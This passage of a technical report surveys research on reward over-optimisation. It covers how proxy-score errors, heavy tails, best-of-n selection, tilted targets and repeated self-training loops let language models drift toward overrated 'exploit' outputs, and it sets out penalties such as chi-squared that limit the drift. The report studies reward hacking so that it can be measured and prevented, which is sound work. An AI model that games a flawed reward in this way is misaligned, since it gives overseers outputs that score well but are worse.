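The gain is how much the chance of true success rises when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. The influence, I, measures how much the choice of action matters. It is the variance of the success probability across the old policy's actions, divided by the square of its mean. The correlation is between each action's effect on the chance of proxy success and its effect on the chance of true success.

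Russo also shows that exact conditioning on true success never lowers the success rate, so whether the proxy helps or harms depends on the sign of the correlation. The influence ratio scales the effect, so conditioning on a proxy can raise the success rate more than conditioning on true success does. If the proxy has four times the influence and a correlation of 0.7, its gain is 1.4 times as large. With the same influence but a correlation of −0.1, the success rate falls by a fifth of the amount that conditioning on true success would have raised it.

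In Russo's illustration, a policy chooses at random among 100 slot-machine arms. One arm reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, with payouts clustered near 0 and 1. The proxy for success is a payout above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable arm passes 92 percent of the time and a typical volatile arm 30 percent, so imitating successes strongly favours the reliable arm. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable arm passes 1.5 percent of the time and the volatile one 6.4 percent. Passing is then negatively correlated with an arm's average payout, and imitating successes lowers the policy's average payout.

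The proposition covers a single, exact update. The updated policy draws different actions, so a correlation that was positive before the update may not stay positive.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Strong steering relies on the highest scores, so its outputs depend on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as the true value plus an error and study what happens as steering grows stronger. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extreme values are more common than any exponential decay would allow.

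A KL penalty gives no protection when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the base model's probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that copies the base model, except that one time in 1,000 it produces an output scoring above 10,000, has a mean score about 15 points higher but a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.02. Raising the cut-off to a million and lowering the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same 15-point gain at a divergence of 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the one-in-1,000 policy would gain about 10 points at a divergence of 10.

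Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy tails always allow such policies. If the error makes the scores heavy-tailed, the true value hardly changes, because the policy almost always behaves like the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The tilted target also cannot be normalized, because Z is infinite. A real language model has finitely many outputs, so its Z is finite, but a few greatly over-scored outputs can still make up nearly all of it.

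In the opposite case, the error has light tails and is independent of the true value v. The factor exp((v + error)/β) is then the product of exp(v/β) and exp(error/β), and the average of the second term is the same for every v. The true values in the tilted target therefore have the same distribution as they would with a perfect score. The only harm the error does is to make the sampler move further from the base model than it needs to. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case the mean true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided the true value has no upper limit.

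They find a similar split for threshold targets. If the error is independent and its tails are heavy enough, the mean true value of the passing outputs returns to the base model's mean as the threshold rises. If its tails are lighter than any exponential, the mean grows without limit.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as the error's tails. In the three-reply example, the error is 0, 0 or 11 and has no tail, but the 11 falls on the reply with the lowest true value. Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the true value is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every true value. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. A score of 10 then almost always comes from an output in that range with a large positive error. As the score rises, the average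 true value approaches a finite limit instead of growing indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the outputs in that range with the highest true values are still the most likely to reach a high score.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the corresponding cases for best-of-n when the true value is bounded:

| Score error | Mean true value as n grows |
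|---|---|
| Normal, independent | Rises toward the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Levels off between the base mean and the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to the base mean, often after a rise |
| Normal, but widest for outputs of low true value | Can end below the base mean |

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did a smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings. They also searched for strings that Starling 7B would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it one time in 100 would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the mean score by less than 0.03.

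This is good evidence against very heavy tails within the sampled range, but 16,000 draws provide little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000. The evidence also concerns only scores, so it doesn't show whether the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is the likely reason earlier experiments found over-optimization.

### Measured over-optimization curves

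The best known of those experiments is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxies on its preferences, and measured the gold score as they optimised each proxy harder. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and then declined, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of training data but found no simple law for its effect.

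Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the true values of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the designer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses. The improvement over the base model is then at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K applies even to a perfect score. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others. Spending more divergence than about log(pM) therefore gains nothing.

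In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model compared responses from a small chat model, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on M of these comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. Aouad and colleagues then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew in line with √(log M), which explained between 95 and 99 percent of the variation across proxies. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Under either fit, the score improves slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

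The theory explains why the true value stops rising as optimisation increases, but not why it then falls. The proofs assume that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true value given the comparisons, so its scores for the outputs it selects are correct on average. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower the expected true value. For the true value to fall, the proxy must systematically overestimate the outputs it ranks highest.

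Gui and colleagues make this exact for best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at quantile u of the proxy score, so that Q(0.99) describes outputs that outscore 99 percent of the base model's. The mean true value of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, this average gives more weight to the top of the score range. At n = 64, half of the selected outputs come from about the top 1 percent. Gui and colleagues prove that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that V has no more turning points than Q. They also show that a flaw in the top fraction δ of scores can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of true values. For δ = 0.001 and n = 100, this factor is 9.5 percent, as in the three-reply example. In that example, the mean true value of best-of-n is 1.23 at n = 10, peaks at 1.71 at n = 33, and falls to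 1.33 at n = 100 and −2.43 at n = 1,000.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to a perfect score makes every score wrong but changes no ranking. Best-of-n therefore selects the same outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It calls the point where a rise becomes a fall the hacking threshold.

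To find out how common declines are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on public data from five tasks whose answers could be checked for correctness: mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Each prompt had 32 answers. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 32. With three other models, any selection reduced correctness. Starling-7B, apparently the model whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, lost 16.5 points. The largest, Nemotron-340B, lost 7.6.

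In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model scored the same 256 answers per problem in two formats. When the input included both the question and the answer, correctness peaked at n = 64 and barely declined afterwards. With the answer alone, it peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual chat format did not produce a clear decline, so the missing question was not the whole cause.

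These results suggest that serious errors near the top of the range are uncommon in current reward models, at least outside programming. But a pool of 32 answers rarely contains an exploit with a base probability of 0.001. Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 responses per prompt, which would include a one-in-a-million exploit on fewer than 1 percent of prompts. A learned proposal can produce such outputs routinely, so a proxy that passed either test could still fail when used with one.

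### From best-of-n to tilted targets

Much of this evidence comes from best-of-n, whereas learned proposals usually aim at a tilted target. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that the two distributions become similar for long outputs if both have the same KL budget of δ per token, which means taking n = exp(δm) for m tokens. As m grows, the KL divergence between them, divided by m, goes to zero. An earlier proof required tokens to be independent, but theirs allows each token to depend on a fixed number of preceding ones. Their proof also assumes that the score is a sum of local terms.

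The result makes it reasonable to expect the two methods to behave similarly, but it is too weak to justify applying measurements of one to the other. A divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens is only 0.01 per token, but it can make some outputs thousands of times more probable under one distribution. The required n is also impractically large unless the steering is weak. For 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.01 per token needs 22,000 draws, and 0.05 per token needs more than 10²¹. Most importantly, when a score is the sum of many small local terms, no isolated exploit can score far above the rest.

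Such a jump makes a large difference. In the three-reply example, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 2.44 from the base model. The tilted target with the same divergence has β of about 0.84:

| Method | Exploits | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 1.33 |
| Tilted target, same divergence | 40% | −1.32 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores and can't multiply any output's probability by more than n. Tilting also depends on the size of the score, so an exploit that scores 6 gains far more probability than one that scores 2.1. If the exploit scored 2.1, even the β = 0.5 target would contain only 1 percent exploits and have a mean true value of 1.64, while the best-of-100 distribution would stay the same. Tilting is therefore more dangerous than best-of-n when the proxy greatly overrates a rare output, but safer when it overrates it slightly.

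For single-step outputs, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that the methods agree exactly when the base model's scores have an upper limit b and fall below it by an exponentially distributed amount, with mean (n − 1)β in this report's notation. Real scores will seldom follow this distribution exactly. Aouad and colleagues offer some evidence that the methods behave alike in practice, since their √(log M) law fitted the peak gold score equally well for both. But they computed both methods' results from the same 8,192 responses per prompt, so neither method could produce an output outside that pool.

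Best-of-n does not avoid the problem in general either. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that it is optimal for win rate (the share of comparisons its outputs win) when n is well chosen, but that it is still open to reward hacking.

### Errors on improbable outputs

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify score errors by their effect on training with policy gradient, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO. Some errors are harmless because the wrong score is still below average, so training does not favour the output. Others are harmless because the output is improbable, which seems to offer reassurance about rare exploits.

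The second finding follows from the way policy gradient works. In the simplest version of their model, each output y has its own logit, a number that determines its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average r),

where π is the current policy. In the three-reply example, the rate at the start of training is 0.099 × 1.80 = 0.178 for good replies and 0.001 × 5.80 = 0.0058 for exploits. Good replies gain about 30 times faster, despite their lower score. This is not a matter of failing to sample the exploits, because the calculation uses exact gradients that include every output.

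Shang and colleagues prove that training on the flawed score stays close to training on the true one for a time T if the wrongly scored outputs are improbable enough at the start. The required probability falls steeply as T grows. If errors are at most one point and feature vectors have length one, keeping the two policies within 0.01 of each other in total variation requires a starting probability below about one in a million for T = 1, and below one in 24 billion for T = 2. The result therefore covers only a limited period of training. In the three-reply example, exact gradient ascent without a KL penalty would first concentrate on the good replies, but it would still reach the exploit much later, because the exploit has the highest score.

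Practical evidence is also limited. Shang and colleagues tested whether reward-model evaluations predict training results better when they give less weight to errors on improbable outputs. Across four language models and 13 reward models, this did not consistently improve the predictions.

A proposal that targets improbable outputs can remove the protection, depending on how training uses the draws. The table shows how much each kind of reply contributes, on average, to the first update in the three-reply example. The proposal, q, draws all three kinds equally often, and the policy-gradient rows use the average score under the policy.

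| Training method | Contribution of an output | Exploits relative to good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, draws from the policy | π · (r − average r) | 0.03 |
| Policy gradient, draws from q with weights π/q | π · (r − average r) | 0.03 |
| Policy gradient, draws from q without weights | q · (r − average r) | 3.2 |
| Weighted refit toward the tilted target, β = 0.5 | p0 · exp(r/β) | 30 |

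If importance weights correct the proposal's samples back to the policy, the proposal changes only the noise in the gradient. An output that exploits an error in the score then still has little effect on average if the policy rarely produces it. Without the weights, that output contributes to the gradient in proportion to how often the proposal draws it.

A weighted refit toward the tilted target, as in DPG, loses the protection even though its weights are correct. It multiplies each output's contribution by its base probability, but also by exp(r/β), which grows much faster than the score r. The exploit is 99 times rarer than a good reply, but at β = 0.5 its 4-point lead in score offsets being about 3,000 times rarer. At β = 0.05, which Wang and colleagues used for images, a low base probability protects against an overrated output only if the output is almost impossible under the base model.

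## What repeated reweighting does to score errors

Many training pipelines repeat the reweighting step. In each round, they sample from the latest model, favour the outputs that score well and retrain on them. This repetition can magnify errors in the score, depending mostly on whether each round still uses the base model as a reference.

### Compounding and anchored loops

Suppose that each round tilts the model left by the previous round. Writing ∝ for "proportional to", the first round gives p_1(x) ∝ p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β). The second round multiplies p_1 by the same factor, and so on, so that after t rounds

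p_t(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp(t·r(x)/β).

After t rounds, the result is the base model tilted once with β/t in place of β, so steering gets stronger every round even though the designer never changes β. In the three-reply example with β = 2, rounds 1, 2 and 4 exactly match the earlier table's rows for β = 2, 1 and 0.5. The share of exploits rises from 0.1 percent in the base model to 1.7, 19.8, 74 and 96 percent over rounds 1 through 4. Only the first round improves the mean true value.

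Score errors compound at the same rate. At β = 2, overrating an output by one point multiplies its odds by 1.6 in one round and by 148 over ten. Brookes and Listgarten's method, DbAS, does something similar with probabilities. With a fixed threshold, t exact rounds give p0(x)·P(S∣x)^t, up to rescaling. A sequence the oracle rates at 0.98 then gains on one rated at 0.5 by a factor of about 2 in the first round and about 840 over ten, even if the oracle ranks the two in the wrong order.

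An anchored loop keeps the ratio p0(x)/q(x) in the weights, as CbAS does. The table compares the two kinds of weight at the start of round two, when the proposal q is the exact result of round one.

| Reply | Share of q | Weight exp(r/β) | Weight exp(r/β)·p0/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 1 | 1.19 |
| Good | 22.6% | 2.7 | 1.19 |
| Exploit | 1.7% | 20.1 | 1.19 |

Refitting doesn't change the model when the weights include the ratio, because the weights are then all equal. Omitting the ratio gives exploits another twentyfold advantage over ordinary replies.

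An anchored loop can still do harm because its fixed target includes the score's errors. With β = 0.5, the share of exploits would rise toward 96 percent and level off there.

Denker and colleagues tested their anchored method on a problem where they knew the target exactly. The base distribution had 25 clusters in a grid, and the target kept only the five on one diagonal. Over ten rounds of 10,000 draws, the distance between the model's samples and the target fell steadily. The score was exact and the batches were large for a two-dimensional problem, so the test confirms that the loop moves toward its target under favourable conditions.

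### Which common loops are anchored

The simplest loop ranks the model's own samples by reward, fine-tunes the model on the top ones and repeats. Denker and colleagues name two well-known versions, ReST and RAFT. Neither the ranking nor the filtering uses the base model p0, so nothing in the loop keeps the model close to it. If each round keeps the top tenth of samples and the fit is exact, after three rounds the model samples only from the top thousandth of the base model's outputs.

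Restarting the network from the base model's parameters each round doesn't anchor this kind of loop to the base model. The training examples still come from the previous round's model, and a network that fits them exactly learns the same distribution whatever its starting parameters. A network that fits them incompletely will stay nearer the base model, but no one has chosen how much nearer.

*BOND* (2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n and then repeats the process on the result. Best-of-n applied M times equals best-of-n^M from the base model, so five rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-1,024. In the three-reply example, the mean true value after each of the five rounds is 0.66, 1.52, 1.56, 0.42 and −2.49. A designer who checked the true value after two or three rounds would see it still rising and have good reason to continue. BOND calls the model it imitates a "moving anchor", but the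 loop is unanchored in the sense used here because that model moves with training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with an implicit KL penalty for departing from a reference model. Standard DPO keeps the reference fixed, which anchors the trained model. Iterative DPO usually uses each round's model as the next reference, so the reweightings compound. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each such round brings the model closer, in KL divergence, to the optimum implied by the source of the preferences. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) treats the same mechanism as a hazard, because a bias learned from noisy preferences passes into the next reference and may grow. Both can be right, since the quality of the optimum in the proof depends on the quality of the preferences.

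One argument for moving the reference comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best reply at least one time in six. Plain policy gradient then drives that reply's probability nearly to zero while the average reward rises, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't help, because it must be weak for the model to get close to the maximum reward. Resetting the reference to the latest model allows a strong penalty in each round, and the model still eventually reaches the maximum. Huang and colleagues analyse variants of PPO with such resets and point to similar practice in training the DeepSeek and Kimi language models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which a moving reference gave better results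 than a fixed one.

The guarantee applies to the reward used in training, so in the three-reply example such a method would reliably reach the exploit. Resets are therefore much better suited to tasks with a nearly exact score, such as mathematics problems with known answers, than to tasks where a learned model replaces human judgement.

DAR, a method from *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), lies between the two kinds of loop. Each round aims at p0^α · p_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β), where α is between 0 and 1 and A is the reward minus its average for the prompt. Subtracting the average doesn't change the target after rescaling. If the current model carries s tilts, the next one carries (1 − α)·s + 1, so the number of tilts settles at 1/α and the final tilt is steeper than β alone suggests. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the model carries 1, 1.5 and 1.75 tilts after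 the first three rounds and approaches 2, which is equivalent to one tilt with β = 1.

| Loop | Base model in each round | Result of t exact rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top tenth and retrain | no | base model's top 1 in 10^t |
| Imitate best-of-n, repeatedly | no | best-of-n^t |
| KL penalty toward the latest model | no | tilt with β/t |
| DAR | partly | tilt approaching αβ |
| KL penalty toward the base model | yes | tilt with β |
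| Weights that include p0/q | yes | tilt with β |

Iterative tilting compounds on purpose, but it stops once its small tilts add up to the intended one.

### Small batches

In practice, each round refits the model to a finite batch of samples. In the three-reply example, a batch of 100 draws from the base model has a 9.5 percent chance of including at least one exploit. If the first tilt at β = 2 was exact, exploits make up 1.7 percent of the new model's output, and the chance rises to 82 percent for a batch of the same size in round two. Exploits were rare enough in the previous section to protect the weak sampler, but one round of reweighting largely removes that protection.

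When the first refit also uses only 100 draws, the outcome depends on whether those draws happen to include an exploit. In about nine runs in ten, they don't. A model that reproduced its weighted batch exactly would never write an exploit again, and the loop would settle on good replies. In most of the remaining runs, the batch contains a single exploit with about 15 percent of the total weight, nine times the correct share. One more round raises that to about 70 percent. Averaged over many runs, the share after round one is close to the correct 1.7 percent, but hardly any individual run is near that figure.

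Losing the exploit is lucky, but a rare reply that really was excellent would disappear in the same way. As with CbAS, anchoring can't bring back replies that the proposal no longer draws. A neural network seldom reduces a reply's probability to zero, but this makes little difference if the reply doesn't appear in the next thousand batches.

Steep weights make such losses more likely. At β = 0.5, an exploit in a batch of 100 has a weight of about 163,000, compared with 55 for a good reply and 1 for an ordinary one. The effective sample size is 1.0, so the refit is in effect training on copies of one reply. At β = 2, a batch with one exploit has an effective sample size of about 33. This is a good reason to take small steps, but in an unanchored loop they add up. In an anchored loop, the ratio p0/q can make the weights even more uneven, which is why Denker and colleagues use clipping. Dropping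 the ratio avoids this problem but removes the anchor.

A model trained repeatedly on random batches of its own outputs can lose variety even without a score. Each output type's share stays the same on average but varies randomly from round to round, and a type that reaches zero cannot return. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how, in loops with no original data, rare patterns fade first and the distribution ends on a single outcome.

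The wandering is slower with larger batches, and some experiments suggest that it matters less than the theory might imply. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. Without selection, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In one version, which used free-form documents, the trait rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. The exceptions were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 outputs per round, but with 26 seed examples it nearly vanished by the sixth round. In another series, with 250 or 1,000 outputs per round, a mystical, effusive tone stayed roughly constant. This matches the formula, in which outputs with equal scores get equal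 weights, so an exact refit changes nothing.

Roe and colleagues ran DPO with the latest model's replies as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When each round continued from the previous model, which also served as the reference, the traits often grew until they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, they mostly didn't. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its growth stopped after the second round. For superstitious optimism, the growth didn't immediately reduce variety. A measure of how widely the model spreads its probability at first rose along with the trait, and it fell in the runs where the text became incoherent.

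### Retraining on selected outputs

The theory of such loops began with a concern about the web, where users of image generators publish their favourite of several versions and so supply training data for the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this as drawing K candidates from the current model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r). As K goes to infinity, each round converges to the tilt described above with β = 1, so t rounds amount to a single tilt with β = 1/t.

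For any K of at least 2, they prove that the model converges to the base model restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. The average of exp(r) rises every round by an amount that depends on how much exp(r) still varies, and that variation goes to zero. Diversity survives only among outputs that tie for the top score, which keep their relative odds from the base model. A small K slows convergence, because one round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, but the end point is the same.

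Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and retrained on 2,500 selected ones. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes. Another run scored each image by the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. This score doesn't target a particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and this slight effect grew into a visible bias as the class proportions drifted further apart every round.

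Mixing in original data reduced this drift. With two thirds real images and one third selected ones, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average score rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a loop can move when the share of original data exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. This threshold is half for two candidates and three quarters for four. With two candidates and 80 percent original data, no output can become more than a third more probable than under the base model, so an exploit that appears in one of every 1,000 outputs could rise to at most one in 750.

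*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to people who disagree and choose inconsistently. It proves that without original data, the limit is unstable under small errors in the score. Suppose the base model produces A and B equally often and both deserve the same score, so the loop should leave them at 50 percent each. If the score overrates A by 0.01, the loop ends with A alone, although at β = 1 A takes about 460 rounds to reach 99 percent. If half the data is original and K is very large, A settles at 50.25 percent.

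Zhao, Fu and Pham also give a formula for the limit of the mixed loop when K is very large. Applied to the three-reply example at β = 2, with samples from the base model as the original data, it allows a comparison with the other loops:

| Loop, after many rounds | Exploits | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that include p0/q | 1.7% | 0.37 |
| 90% base-model samples each round | 4.6% | −0.02 |
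| DAR with α = 0.5 | 19.8% | −0.27 |
| 50% base-model samples each round | 47% | −2.23 |
| No base model | 100% | −5 |

A loop can therefore be stable and still end up far from the base model. With half original data, the other half of each training set is still selected from the latest model, and eventually nearly all of that half consists of exploits. This mix guarantees that every output keeps at least half its base probability, which protects variety better than quality. In this example, even 90 percent original data leaves the mean true value below the base model's 0.19, while an anchored loop at the same β raises it above 0.19. The small-K bound is much more reassuring, but it relies on a weak selection step.

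Deliberate errors are harder to dilute with real data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 loop with malicious selections among the synthetic images and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage. Ordinary errors may stay hidden for a while. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), filtering a model's outputs through a verifier helps at first by removing noise, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's judgments, including its biases. Early gains are therefore poor evidence that further rounds are safe. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also updates the score between rounds, found that restarting from the base policy was most robust.

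Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, preserve diversity without original data by picking one of two scores at random for each selection. If each score rates the other's highest-rated outputs low enough, the loop keeps both groups, in proportions close to how often each score is used. This prevents collapse onto one kind of output, but it doesn't remove exploits. Suppose that in the three-reply example a second score rates exploits at 0 and everything else correctly, and is used for half of the selections. At β = 2 and with many candidates, the loop ends with about 71 percent exploits and 29 percent good replies, because the flawed score favours exploits far more strongly than the accurate one penalises them.

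## Limiting how far the sampler moves from the base model

Measuring the true objective is expensive, so many remedies leave the proxy score unchanged and limit how far the sampler can move from the base model to raise it. The simplest is to anchor the sampler to the base model, which stops errors from compounding over rounds. For a single target, however, anchoring helps only while sound outputs also pass the proxy-score threshold.

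In the three-reply example with a threshold of 2, exploits make up only 1 percent of the anchored target, which has a mean true value of 1.93. If a proposal drew all three kinds of reply equally often and its weights omitted the base model, exploits would make up half of the passing replies and the mean true value would be −1.5. At a threshold of 6, both methods always return an exploit, because only exploits pass and the base model's probabilities can only set the proportions among outputs that pass.

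Suppose sound outputs become ten times rarer with each extra point of score, so that one in 10,000 reaches a score of 4 and one in a million reaches 6. Suppose also that exploits have a total probability of one in a million and pass every threshold. Exploits then make up 1 percent of an anchored target at a threshold of 4, half of it at 6 and 99 percent at 8. A trust region like the one in TRI-TSMC doesn't change these figures, because it limits the step in each round, not the final target.

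### A penalty that makes the tilt linear

The exponential in the tilted target comes from the KL penalty. A different penalty gives a gentler tilt. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over draws from the base model, of the squared relative change in probability:

χ²(q‖p0) = E_{p0}[(q(x)/p0(x) − 1)²].

Consider the distribution q that maximises the mean score minus half this divergence, E_q[r] − (β/2)·χ²(q‖p0). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the objective. The quantity r(x) − β·q(x)/p0(x) must therefore be the same for every output that q produces. Calling that constant λ and solving for q gives

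q(x) = p0(x) · max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the probabilities add up to one. A KL penalty leads to the same condition with log(q/p0) in place of q/p0, which is why its tilt is exponential.

With β = 1 in the three-reply example, λ is −0.796. Ordinary replies get 0.8 times their base probability, good ones 2.8 times and exploits 6.8 times. The KL tilt with β = 2 reaches a similar mean score but multiplies the exploits by 17. The gap widens with stronger steering:

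| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 2 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 71.6% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| KL, β = 0.96 | 40.7% | 35.9% | 23.4% | 2.12 | −0.45 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.2 | 0% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 2.12 | 1.79 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 0% | 59.4% | 40.6% | 3.62 | −0.84 |

The two targets with a mean proxy score of 2.12 look equally good to a designer who sees only the proxy, but one is worse than the base model and the other is close to the best result possible in this example. The last row shows that a weak chi-squared penalty also fails. The mean true value drops below the base model's once β falls below about 0.016.

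The chi-squared penalty also blocks the policies that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous under a KL penalty. The earlier policy that scored above 10,000 one time in 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.02 from the base model but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

This protection also limits how much a learned proposal can favor rare outputs. If scores range from 0 to R, the linear tilt can make an output at most 1 + R/β times as probable as under the base model. With R = 6 and β = 1, the limit is sevenfold. To return a one-in-a-million protein half the time, a designer would need a factor of 500,000 and so a β of about 0.00001. At that β, the linear tilt keeps little except the highest-scoring outputs, as a strict threshold would, and the protection is gone. A chi-squared penalty therefore suits moderate improvements on the base model much better than searches for very rare outputs,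 which are the main reason to learn a proposal.

### What the correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true value after steering. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true value under the base model, and let σ_proxy and σ_true be their standard deviations there. For any q that produces only outputs the base model can produce,

(gain in true value)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in proxy score)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²(q‖p0)) ].

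The proof writes the standardised proxy as ρ times the standardised true value plus a remainder, which has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ² under the base model p0. Moving from p0 to q changes the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under p0, so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²) to the gain in proxy score. Any gain beyond that must come from the true value.

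In the three-reply example, ρ is 0.84. For the chi-squared target with β = 1, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.21 in true value, and the actual gain is 0.33. For the KL tilt with β = 1, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.48, and the actual loss is 0.47. The bound can therefore be nearly exact when a single rare output causes most of the error.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the mean proxy score minus σ_proxy·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ². In the example, this objective yields 95 percent good replies and 5 percent exploits, with a mean true value of about 1.66. But the penalty depends on ρ, which a designer can estimate only by measuring the true value of some outputs. A sample of 100 base draws usually contains no exploit. Without one, proxy and true value would agree perfectly in the sample, the estimate of ρ would be 1, and the penalty would be zero.

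Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in tasks where a policy takes many actions in a row. Penalising changes in the policy's choice of action may not be enough in these tasks, because small changes can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment whose proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore also penalised changes in the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations a policy encounters and actions it takes in them. They estimated this change with a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

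| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Using some penalty matters far more than which one is used. Measuring change in occupancy instead of actions helps a good deal in the glucose simulation, while switching from KL to chi-squared makes a large difference only in the small grid world. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, with −10.24. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, measuring change in actions is equivalent to measuring it in occupancy. The chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 there and the KL penalty 16.81, but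 the KL runs had a spread of 0.27, so the difference could be chance. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

### Pessimistic sampling

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the chi-squared penalty without training a model. Its method, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N replies from the base model and uses their scores to estimate a threshold λ. It then draws more replies, rejects any whose score r is below λ, and accepts each of the others with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), where R is the highest possible score. It outputs the first reply it accepts.

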